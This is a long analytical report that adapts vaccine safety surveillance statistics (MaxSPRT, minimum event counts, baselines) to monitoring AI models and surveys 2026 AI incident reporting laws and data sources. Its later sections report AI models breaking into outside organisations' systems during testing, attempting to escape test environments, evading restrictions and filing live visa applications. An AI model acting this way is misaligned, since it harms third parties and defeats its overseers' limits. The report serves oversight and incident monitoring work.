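The best minimum shortens the wait by 9% at RR = 1.5, 5% at RR = 2 and 3% at RR = 3. Kulldorff and Silva call the improvement "modest", but add that there is no reason not to use the better designs. That seems fair for small minimums, since the change takes one line of code. The losses from a large minimum are much bigger than these gains. At RR = 10, a minimum of ten triples the wait.

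Percentages can also mislead, because three times a very short wait may still be short. A more useful measure is the number of extra events the product causes before the alarm, calculated as (RR − 1) multiplied by the time to alarm. Compared with no minimum, a minimum of three events reduces this number by 0.8 at RR = 1.5 and increases it by 0.3 at RR = 10. With a minimum of six, the reduction at RR = 1.5 is 1.3 and the increase at RR = 10 is 2.5. With a minimum of ten, they are 1.6 and 6.1.

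Kulldorff and Silva also argue that early detection matters more when the relative risk is high, because more people are being harmed, so they don't recommend the large minimums that work best for slight increases in risk. Their rule of thumb is a minimum of three to six events, and they suggest four for anyone who wants a single number. In the current software manual, Silva and Kulldorff still call three to six "often a good choice".

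Judged by the number of extra events, the lower half of that range looks safer. Even M = 4 delays the alarm slightly at RR = 10, where the fourth event arrives after 0.4 expected events on average, compared with 0.32 for an alarm with no minimum. That delay adds at least 0.7 extra events. A team that considers tenfold risks very unlikely could reasonably choose six. Vaccine teams have some reason to consider them unlikely, at least for common reactions, because clinical trials would probably have revealed a large increase. A developer that tests less thoroughly before release has less reason to be confident.

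### When surveillance is short

Twenty months is a long time to monitor an AI model, and a developer may replace the model after only one or two expected events of a rare kind. Vaccine teams meet the same problem with seasonal influenza vaccines. Leite, Thomas and Andrews (2017), in *Implementing near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using the Clinical Practice Research Datalink*, used UK general practice records to study Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after influenza vaccination in people aged 65 and over. Despite 533,110 vaccinations in the 2013–14 season, they expected only 1.89 cases within the risk period. They calculated the power of the MaxSPRT with three different minimums:

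| M | Power at RR = 2 | Power at RR = 4 | Power at RR = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 78% | 91% |
| 2 | 28% | 82% | 93% |
| 4 | 33% | 86% | 95% |

A minimum of four events adds eight percentage points of power at both RR = 2 and RR = 4, more than any minimum adds at RR = 2 in the 20-event example. For a fourfold risk, the expected alarm came in the fourth month with every minimum used. For a fivefold risk, it came in the third month with a minimum of one or two and in the fourth with a minimum of four. Because the records arrived in monthly releases, a delay of a few weeks can be absent from these figures, or a small delay can appear as a full month.

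In Kulldorff and Silva's calculations for T = 1, a minimum of three events still raises power from 57% to 67% at RR = 4, but the average alarm now comes later, after 0.51 expected events instead of 0.39.

A minimum of four is too high for a test this short. A harmless product with one expected event has four or more only 1.9% of the time, so even a rule that raises an alarm whenever a fourth event occurs can't use the full 5% allowed for false alarms. At RR = 2, four or more events occur 14% of the time, which limits the test's power to 14%, compared with 18.5% with no minimum and 23% with a minimum of three. Kulldorff and Silva's table of critical values has no entry for a minimum of four with one expected event. The general advice to use a minimum of four doesn't suit a developer who expects one leak during a model's whole period of use.

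### Waiting for use instead of events

A developer worried about early false alarms might prefer to start testing only after the model has seen some use. Suppose it starts testing for leaks when the expected count reaches three, after three months, and T is still 20. If the model doubles the risk, the delay looks harmless, because power rises from 92.1% to 95.2% and the time to alarm increases only from 6.96 to 7.06 expected events.

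If the model multiplies the risk by ten and testing starts after three expected events, the alarm comes as soon as testing begins, at 3.00 expected events. By then about 30 leaks have occurred. If testing instead starts on the first day with a minimum of three events, the alarm comes after an average of ten days and about three leaks. Kulldorff and Silva also find that the alarm comes as soon as testing begins when the start is delayed to six or ten expected events, at 6.00 and 10.00 respectively.

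A minimum event count and a delayed start both prevent alarms based on very little data. A dangerous product reaches a minimum count sooner than a harmless one because it causes events faster, but it doesn't shorten a delayed start, which depends on how much the product has been used. A minimum count doesn't save the developer any work, because the first few events could come at any time and monitoring still has to begin with the first user.

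Delaying the first test sometimes speeds up detection of a slight increase in risk. With T = 100 and RR = 1.5, starting at six expected events cuts the time to alarm from 29.9 to 27.0. But requiring at least ten events also gives 27.0, without leaving anyone unprotected at the start. Kulldorff and Silva see no reason to delay deliberately, and *Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post-market drug and vaccine safety surveillance* likewise advises testing whenever new data arrive.

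If monitoring has to start late, for instance because the data feed isn't ready at launch, the developer should calculate a new critical value for the late start. With T = 20 and a start at three expected events, it is 2.847 instead of 3.628. Keeping the old critical value and ignoring the missed period makes the test conservative, as an improvised minimum does. Applying the old value retrospectively to the missed period keeps the false alarm probability correct but delays some alarms for no benefit. If the start is delayed by at least one expected event, adding a minimum of four events makes no difference, because the test would not raise an alarm on fewer than four anyway.

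### What exact calculation leaves open

Which minimum a safety team should choose depends on how likely different relative risks are, and the team can't learn that from exact Poisson probabilities. Given the same results, a team that expects slight increases could reasonably choose a minimum of six events, while one that fears a tenfold increase could reasonably choose three.

The calculations also assume that the relative risk is the same from the first user to the last. An AI model may become more harmful partway through surveillance, perhaps because the developer updates it or because users discover a new way to misuse it. The minimum count would then have little effect in either direction. After six months with one leak expected a month, even a harmless model will have reached the minimum of four leaks 85% of the time. For complaints that arrive three times a week, the same is true after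 two weeks. Once Kulldorff and Silva's minimum has been met, its only remaining effect is the lower threshold.

Exact arithmetic also cannot establish that the expected count is right. Leite and colleagues based theirs on 33 past cases, well over the recommended five times T. But chance alone would typically move a count of 33 by about 17% in either direction, and the test does not account for this variation.

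## What happened when the tests were run on real vaccines

The VSD's record suggests how often the tests raise false alarms in practice, when investigators have to estimate the expected count. According to Davis, the network began routine weekly sequential testing in 2005. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of this surveillance, which covered 9.2 million people a year in eight health care organisations. Investigators monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven possible harms chosen in advance. The tests raised ten alarms. One led to a change in national vaccination policy, and the investigators concluded that the other nine were spurious.

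### Nine spurious alarms

Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests. If every test has a 5% false alarm probability and all the vaccines are harmless, one or two alarms should occur by chance. With 35 independent tests, the probability of nine or more alarms is about 1 in 24,000. The real tests were probably not independent, because a single fault in the data can affect several outcomes, but alarms caused by such a fault would not be due to chance.

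Yih and colleagues list six causes: chance, imprecise baseline rates, changes over time in how often a disease occurred or how doctors coded it, unsuitable comparison groups, other differences between the groups that affected the outcome, and wrong diagnosis codes. They have since corrected some of these problems but expect others to arise in any active surveillance system.

A minimum event count deals with only a small part of this list. It can prevent an alarm based on one or two chance or miscoded cases, but if the baseline is too low, "excess" cases will keep accumulating until they reach any minimum.

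The VSD team investigated its alarms internally and reported only the confirmed one to outside bodies. A developer with the same record who announced every alarm immediately would issue nine mistaken warnings for each correct one. The surveillance was also useful when it raised no alarm, because investigators could quickly give policymakers an up-to-date estimate of the risk if concern about a vaccine arose elsewhere.

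A list of alarms doesn't show how many real harms the tests missed, but investigators can check this by running the tests on old records where they already know which drugs caused which harms. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) describes doing this with the MaxSPRT, using data on prescription drugs from nine US health plans. The test raised an alarm for four of five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after the start of surveillance, and for neither of two drug–event pairs chosen as negative controls. This is encouraging, but seven pairs are too few to estimate an error rate.

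### The seizure alarm and how investigators checked it

The confirmed alarm concerned MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). US regulators licensed it in 2005. A year later, the committee that advises CDC on vaccination said it preferred MMRV to separate MMR and varicella injections on the same day. Trials had found more fever after MMRV, but nobody knew whether it also caused more febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever).

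*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) describes weekly monitoring of six outcomes that began in 2007. For seizures, the researchers counted emergency and hospital cases among children aged 12 to 23 months in the 42 days after vaccination and compared the total with the number expected from the rate after MMR vaccination in 2000–2006. The seizure alarm was based on about 43,000 doses of the combination vaccine given between February 2006 and August 2007. At the seizure rates in the study's final data, that many doses would be followed by about 40 seizures on days 7 to 10, compared with about 20 after separate injections. With that many cases, requiring a minimum of three to six events would have made no difference to the alarm.

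An excess of diagnosis codes could have had several explanations, so the investigators checked it in different ways. One was chart review, in which trained staff who did not know which vaccine a child had received read the medical records to see whether each coded event had happened. Of 451 seizure cases with usable records, 94% were acute seizures and 87% were febrile seizures, and the confirmation rate was similar for the two groups of children.

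The investigators also used a *temporal scan*, which looks for a period after vaccination in which cases cluster. The software tested every window from 1 to 21 days long and corrected for these hundreds of tests. Seizures after MMRV clustered on days 8 to 10, at 7.6 times the rate on other days. After separate injections, they clustered on days 7 to 10, at four times the rate on other days. They did not cluster after varicella vaccine alone. Visits to doctors for fever peaked on the same days. A change in coding or record-keeping would be unlikely to affect those few days more than the rest of the six weeks.

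A third check used only children who had had a seizure. It compared how often the seizure fell on days 7 to 10, rather than days 43 to 180, in those given MMRV and those given separate injections. Stable differences between the two groups, such as how readily parents seek care, largely cancel out in this comparison. The odds ratio was 1.92, close to the relative risk of 1.98 in the main analysis, which by then covered 83,107 children given MMRV and 376,354 given separate injections. Klein and colleagues estimate one additional febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses. CDC estimates one for every 2,300 to 2,600 doses, based on two studies done after licensing.

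A shorter time window over the right days could have raised the alarm sooner. The excess was confined to a few days, but the test counted seizures over 42 days, which diluted it. In an analysis limited to 2003–2008, the relative risk was 2.46 on days 7 to 10 and 1.44 over the full 42 days. With a critical value of 3.95, a steady ratio of 2 raises an alarm at the 21st event, while a steady ratio of 1.4 takes 78 events. But the investigators could not be sure of the right days in advance, and a short window over the wrong days would have missed the excess.

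Other delays arose outside the test. Children in the network began receiving the vaccine in early 2006, but monitoring didn't begin until 2007. CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* records that the committee heard the findings on February 27, 2008, about two years after the first doses. The committee then withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine. CDC later recommended separate injections for the first dose unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

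### Guillain-Barré syndrome after two vaccines

American adolescents began receiving Menactra, a vaccine against meningococcal disease, in 2005. Soon afterwards, VAERS received a small but worrying number of voluntary reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The vaccine might have caused these cases, or something else might have, such as a circulating virus. The VSD had been monitoring the vaccine since its release, so its investigators could check immediately. Davis reports that they found no increase in the syndrome then or over the following weeks, and that vaccination continued nationally.

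*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes this as a finding of no association. Davis is more cautious, saying that few people in the network had received the vaccine by then and that a definitive answer needed a much larger study. That caution is justified because, as the British influenza example showed, a test with only one or two expected cases of the syndrome will usually miss a doubled risk. The absence of a signal from such a test is weak evidence of safety, although it does make a very large risk less likely.

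Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, showed the opposite pattern, with early alarms that faded as more data came in. Nelson, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *Active Postlicensure Safety Surveillance for Recombinant Zoster Vaccine*, monitored ten main outcomes over 647,833 doses in 2018 and 2019, using earlier recipients of Zostavax, the older shingles vaccine, as the baseline. At the second monthly test, three cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome against 0.6 expected, an estimated relative risk of 5.25, raised an alarm. By the end of surveillance there were six cases against 4.83 expected, and the estimate had fallen to 1.24. Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, also raised an alarm, but the count went from 36 cases against 24 expected to 86 against 96.

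Three cases at that ratio give an LLR of about 2.5, too low for an alarm in the continuous tests described earlier. Nelson and colleagues could use a lower threshold because they tested monthly, started six months into surveillance and expected few cases in total. They wanted early alarms and accepted that some would be false.

Chart review then removed three of the six Guillain-Barré cases because the patients had developed symptoms before vaccination. The baseline was also fragile, since it rested on only five cases among Zostavax recipients. With so few cases, the true expected number could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 11. A test of this length would need about 24 historical cases by the rule of thumb in Silva and Kulldorff's manual. The investigators also compared Shingrix recipients with people who had a routine check-up during the same two years without receiving Shingrix.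 The relative risk was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 2.52, so this comparison didn't rule out a doubling of the risk.

A larger study makes this signal harder to dismiss as another false alarm. *Off-Target Effects of Recombinant Zoster Vaccine* summarises an analysis of 849,397 Shingrix recipients aged 65 and over, which found 2.34 times the risk seen with Zostavax, and 2.84 times in a self-controlled comparison. The increase amounts to about three extra cases per million doses. According to *Herpes Zoster Vaccines*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered the evidence insufficient to establish causation but had a warning added to the vaccine's prescribing information.

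Three extra cases per million doses would mean about two extra cases in the VSD's surveillance, too few to distinguish from chance. The early alarm greatly overstated the risk, but the risk may have been real. A minimum of four cases would have prevented the alarm at that test and perhaps at every later one.

### Waiting for the records

Diagnoses take weeks to reach the health records database. If investigators add newly vaccinated people to the expected count at once, the observed count is too low and a real excess stays hidden. The simplest solution is to wait. Nelson and colleagues waited until 12 weeks after vaccination to include people. They were looking for illness within 42 days, so this left six weeks for the last records to arrive. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes a common rule of waiting until the data are at least 90% complete.

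During the COVID-19 pandemic, some safety teams did not want to wait for late records, so they adjusted the expected count. They used past delays to estimate what share of cases would have reached the database by each test. For example, if ten cases would normally follow a harmless vaccine and 60% of records arrive by the test date, the adjusted expected count is six. Nine recorded cases would then give a relative risk of 1.5, rather than the 0.9 they would give without the adjustment.

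The adjustment works only if the delay stays the same. If hospitals begin to submit records faster and 90% arrive by the test date, the harmless vaccine will have nine recorded cases against an expected six, and the excess will come only from the faster submissions. In the Korean COVID-19 study, Jeong and colleagues found that insurance claims arrived faster during the early pandemic than before it, and they based their adjustment on the faster pattern to reduce false alarms.

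Waiting also adds to the time to alarm, and 12 weeks is much longer than the delay that a minimum of six caused in the data-leak example. Some complaints about an AI model arrive at once, but people whose data it has leaked may not find out for months.

### How much depends on the comparison group

Recent studies still rely mainly on historical baselines. Of the 18 vaccine studies published between 2018 and mid-2024 that *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviews in depth, 78% compared rates in vaccinated people with historical rates from the same database, and 44% used a comparison group observed at the same time. A third used more than one type of comparison. The studies made limited adjustments for other differences between groups, mostly for characteristics such as age, sex and location. Only six of the 18 followed up with a more rigorous analysis, so the review can't update the VSD's figure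 of nine spurious alarms out of ten.

*Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* (Hu, Shoaibi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a baseline year can matter. The study, part of the FDA's vaccine surveillance, covered 4.1 million American children in three insurance databases. Investigators tested 15 outcomes monthly, with a 1% probability of a false alarm per test. The tests raised alarms for two outcomes. Inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining in adolescents was already a known effect of mRNA vaccines, but the alarm for seizures in children aged two to five was new.

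The seizure alarm depended on the year used for comparison. The investigators used 2020 as the baseline, when seizures were unusually rare. The rate in 2022 was 2.2 to 2.4 times as high, so a harmless vaccine given in 2022 would have appeared to more than double the risk. When the team repeated the test with 2022 rates, the alarm disappeared in all three databases. With 2019 rates, it remained for one of the two vaccines, in two databases. There were 72 seizures in all, enough that neither a strict alpha nor a minimum event count could have solved the problem.

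Studies of a vaccine given in pregnancy to protect newborns against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) show a smaller discrepancy. *Sequential safety surveillance of RSVpreF vaccination during pregnancy* (2026) compares 13,619 vaccinated pregnancies with earlier pregnancies and with concurrent ones in which women received other vaccines. Preterm birth, the main worry from the trials, was no more common after RSV vaccination. But from the second of five surveillance periods, the investigators detected an increase in high blood pressure disorders. The relative risk was 1.29 against the earlier pregnancies and 1.14 against the concurrent ones, so using the concurrent group removed about half of the apparent excess.

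The remainder is still disputed. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) reports interim results from a study that matched women on characteristics including earlier high blood pressure disorders and found no statistically significant increase. Final results are due in 2029. *Rethinking Evidence Generation for Vaccine Safety in Pregnancy*, a review from September 2026, cites a VSD analysis that did find an association and says the association warrants continued evaluation. These disorders affected 17% of the vaccinated pregnancies, or more than 2,300 women, and even with that many cases investigators can't easily separate a 14% increase from differences between the groups.

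Errors in the records can still affect a concurrent comparison. *Near real-time surveillance and tree-based data mining* (2025) describes VSD surveillance of RSV vaccines in 436,823 older adults. The investigators compared the weeks just after vaccination with other intervals and tested 12 outcomes every two weeks. The only alarm was for a disorder in which the immune system destroys blood platelets. After chart review, a new analysis of the confirmed cases found no association.

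*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* found no study from this period that used the method for a medicine other than a vaccine. The paper, written by Pfizer employees, suggests that vaccines suit the method because exposure is brief, the harms of interest appear within a fairly well-defined window, and many healthy people receive a new vaccine quickly. An AI model may gain users even faster, but people use it repeatedly, and harm from something like bad financial advice can surface at any time, so a developer would have no set window like days 7 to 10 in which to look for a cluster.

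### Minimum counts in practice

Some of these teams set a minimum event count, and others controlled early alarms in another way or not at all:

| Study | Rule for early alarms | False alarm probability per test | Fewest cases at an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, MMRV | No minimum described | 5% | Probably dozens |
| Nelson and colleagues, Shingrix | First test after six months | 5% | 3 |
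| Hu and colleagues, COVID-19, US children | Testing begins at 3 cases | 1% | Not given |
| Jeong and colleagues, COVID-19, Korea | At least 2 cases | 5% | 2 |

The American and Korean COVID-19 teams also used a *test margin*, which required the rate to exceed the baseline by a set amount before the excess counted as evidence. Unlike a minimum count, which affects only alarms with few cases, a margin filters out slight increases no matter how many cases there are.

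None of these studies ran the same data with and without a minimum count, so none directly measured what the rule gains or loses. The Korean results come closest, because Jeong and colleagues publish the number of cases at each alarm and at the end of the data, which is enough to work out how many alarms a higher minimum would have blocked. They divided vaccinated people by age, vaccine type and dose, and 21 of the groups produced an alarm: nine for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and 12 for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

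| Minimum | Alarms blocked on their original date | Alarms still impossible when the data ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the rule used) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 3 |

These figures leave out any alarms that a recalculated, lower threshold would have added or brought forward. They also do not show how long each alarm would have been delayed. For anaphylaxis after a first dose of mRNA vaccine at ages 18 to 39, the delay would probably have been short, because the alarm came at two cases and the group eventually had 133.

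More troubling, the commonly recommended minimum of four cases would have entirely ruled out two alarms that were probably correct. Both concerned myocarditis in people aged 40 to 64, after the first and second doses of a protein-based vaccine that few Koreans received. Each dose had three cases by the end of the data, against about 0.1 expected. For a single group, chance alone would produce three or more cases about once in 6,500 tries. The Korean authorities listed myocarditis as a possible effect of this type of vaccine in December 2022, six months after the date of the alarms.

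A minimum of two events also allowed at least one doubtful alarm, for anaphylaxis after the second dose of a viral vector vaccine in people aged 40 to 64. The alarm came after two cases, when 0.07 were expected. By the end there were 11 cases, when about five were expected, and the result no longer crossed the threshold after the investigators adjusted for monthly variation in the baseline. A higher minimum would have delayed this alarm and might have prevented it.

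Both examples have weaknesses. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for testing so many groups, and they used whichever annual baseline was lower, 2018 or 2019, to make the tests more sensitive. For myocarditis at ages 18 to 39, the higher baseline was 42% above the one they used. Reports from abroad may also have led Korean doctors to diagnose myocarditis more readily. However, the tests raised no alarm for colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition the researchers included because vaccination should not affect it.

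The study was also retrospective. Its first myocarditis alarm is dated September 30, 2021, more than five months before the authorities recognised the link with mRNA vaccines. Jeong and colleagues note that insurance claims can take three to six months or more to become available, so much of that lead could have disappeared if the tests had been run in real time.

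## What AI incident reports look like as data

In the vaccine studies, investigators counted diagnosed cases among people whose vaccination dates they knew. Anyone monitoring an AI model in late 2026 has to choose among legal notifications, public databases, consumer complaints and the developer's own searches of its records. These sources measure different things, and hardly any include a figure for how much people used the model.

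### What developers must tell governments

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an authority. The report must include the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, but need not include how much people were using the model.

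California's reporting threshold is high enough that losing control of a model, for example, qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test. OpenAI's chief executive considers this the most severe incident the company has seen (Mills 2026, *Scoop*), but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify the EU authorities (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*), so the breach may appear in the EU's records but not in California's.

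SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, says California still has to decide how to triage incident information, among other things. The state's annual anonymised summaries begin in 2027. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the totals may be close to zero, which would give a sequential test almost no events to accumulate. The test is less needed for incidents this severe, because nobody should wait for a fourth one before acting.

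New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline, 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. It also creates an office to monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026). Failure First's *Threat Horizon Q2 2026* (2026) gives the act's starting date as January 2027. The Illinois law has a framework similar to California's.

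In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that these duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. The same is true in California. The deadlines therefore don't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed.

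The US federal government has no comparable statute. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

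The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A *near miss* is an occurrence that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Actions that an attacker directed the agent to take do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

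Near misses could help a sequential test because they should be more common than incidents, which makes it easier to estimate a baseline and detect a rise. But somebody has to judge which risks were foreseeable, and two developers could easily judge differently. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so a simple count would also weight a trivial breach the same as a serious one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, still lists sharing incident information as future work.

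### Public databases and consumer complaints

Public databases have much larger counts, but they rely on what journalists, researchers and users happen to notice. In mid-September 2026, the newest incident in the AI Incident Database was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977. These are identifiers, so the true totals may be slightly lower, but there are probably about 4.7 reports per incident.

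The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. Its roundups give these figures for the past year, with the February–April number worked out from the gap between the incident numbers:

| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

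The first row comes from Atherton's 2025 roundup and the second from the February 2026 edition. Only a small part of these totals concerns how frontier models behave. The latest batch includes 27 incidents of AI-enabled scams and impersonation and 18 involving robotaxis, delivery robots and other physical systems. It also includes 11 incidents in which chatbots may have contributed to self-harm, violence or similar dangers, and 11 involving AI agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse.

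The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically gathers AI incidents from the news. In September 2026, it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the hand-edited database, partly because its definition is broad. For example, the monitor's software classifies a bank's decision to cut 5% of its workforce after adopting AI as an incident because people lost their jobs.

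Another source is the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It collects cases in which AI systems appear to have ignored instructions, lied or escaped their users' control. The observatory relies on posts on the social network X, and most of this year's posts came from software developers (Eastern Eye, 2026). A case is counted only if someone notices it, thinks it significant and posts about it. The observatory says its figures probably understate the problem. They also provide little information about users who never post on X.

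A monitor that combines such sources could easily count the same incident several times. For example, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports into categories. The tracker is useful for studying trends, and its developers have compared eight models' classifications with expert reviewers', but all its incidents come from that database.

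Consumers can complain to the developer or to a public agency. They have no duty to do so and no deadline, and a complaint may concern anything from a wrong answer to a serious injury. Only the developer can compare the number of complaints with how much the model is used, so complaints made directly to the developer come closest to the three-a-week example from earlier sections.

| Source | What it counts | Who must report | Deadline | Is use known? |
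|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery, 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
| New York and Illinois laws | Safety incidents | Frontier developers | 72 hours in New York | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay, or 2–15 days under the code | No |
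| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | Nobody | None binding | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents and the reports about them | Nobody | None | No |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Nobody | None | No, only the volume of AI news |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Cases described on X | Nobody | None | No |
| Consumer complaints | Reports | Nobody | None | Only to the developer |
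| Developers' own searches | Problematic conduct in stored transcripts | Nobody | None | Yes, for the records searched |

### How searches produced the 2026 counts

The best-documented counts of AI incidents from 2026 come from developers who searched their own records. These counts show how incidents come to be counted, but they don't measure how much harm released models cause, because the incidents occurred in testing and internal use.

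After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that the company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

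The first search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from model training and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude, Anthropic's model, then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

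The first search found one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the last found one per 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, although the models had not changed, because Anthropic began with the runs most likely to contain an incident and then added hundreds of millions that were much less likely to contain one.

Neither rate is a usable baseline for a released model, because the models in the tests were told to attack computer systems and lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. Anthropic believes that the same conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, which is plausible but can't be established by searching test records.

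The same kind of source can produce much larger numbers. In September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total included incidents from both internal testing and real-world use, and both successful and failed attempts to evade restrictions. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

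Some of the tests deliberately provoked misconduct. In one experiment, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 could solve its task only by escaping its test environment, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, and 400,000 would produce 6,000. A developer that tests more thoroughly will therefore report more incidents, even if its models are no worse than a competitor's.

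### One cause, several incidents and many reports

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but misconfigured environments gave it to them. The Next Web concludes that this was a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures. Anthropic found that the models had also acted recklessly and misread evidence that they were on the real internet, so the shared setup doesn't fully explain the incidents. But one incident still meant that others were more likely, because the same fault could recur wherever the partner's tests ran.

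The number of events also depends on what is counted as one event. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs that attacked the same target, while each of the others was a single run. Anthropic could count four incidents or seven runs, and someone interested in root causes might count only one. Hoefer describes another episode, in which a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live site. A monitor could record this as one incident or as 20.

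Harm to users after release can also cluster. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for an automated moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. If only one in a hundred complained, the company would receive at least 80 reports about one fault. The system was not a frontier model, but a faulty update to a popular chatbot could also harm many users at once.

News coverage adds more duplicates, and software that merges them can also combine separate incidents. When the observatory announced more than 300 incidents in July, the OECD's monitor treated the news as one incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

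Even a list of AI incidents with no duplicates may contain groups of incidents that share one underlying cause, and investigators often discover that cause only after counting the incidents. The effect on a minimum event count depends on the size of these groups.

### Counts follow publicity and search effort

Anthropic's July search is the clearest example of publicity affecting a count. The company began looking because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and incidents that had gone unrecorded for months became public within days. Two of the affected organisations told Anthropic they had not detected the activity, and the company was still trying to reach the third. A system that relied on victims' reports would have missed at least two of the three.

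The observatory's count nearly doubled in the month of OpenAI's disclosure. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) describes more than 300 cases in July. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives exact counts of 158 in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far in the year.

Publicity may have contributed to the July figure, but OpenAI made its disclosure late in the month, so the timing is weak evidence for it. June was probably a quiet month. The months other than June and July had 1,200 cases in total, an average of at least 200 each. July was at most about 50% above that average, compared with 94% above June. Without monthly figures for how many people used AI agents and posted about them, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the models' conduct.

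Search effort has a more obvious effect on the AI Incident Database. Atherton says reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led him to examine local coverage and work backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in the May–July batch concern Kosovo. They equal more than a third of the increase over the previous quarter, and they came from one editor's decision to investigate the country. Atherton warns that such concentrations do not measure how often harm occurred and partly reflect what he was researching.

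Dividing by the volume of news doesn't solve the problem. The OECD's monitor shows incidents as a share of all AI events in the news, and the OECD notes that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more media attention. The share can fall because models have become safer, because more people use them without harm, or because journalists are writing more about company earnings and new products. A vaccine team would get an equally ambiguous result if it divided seizures by the number of newspaper articles about vaccination.

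Incentives can also reduce reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report may give a plaintiff or prosecutor useful evidence of what a company knew and when. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. GovAI therefore recommends trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. If governments adopt this, reports should increase, and a monitor would have to treat the date of the change as a break in the data.

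### Delays of days or months

Nobody knew about several of the 2026 incidents until long after they had happened:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| Three intrusions disclosed in July | April at the earliest | Late July | Up to about three months |
| False tip to a police department | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

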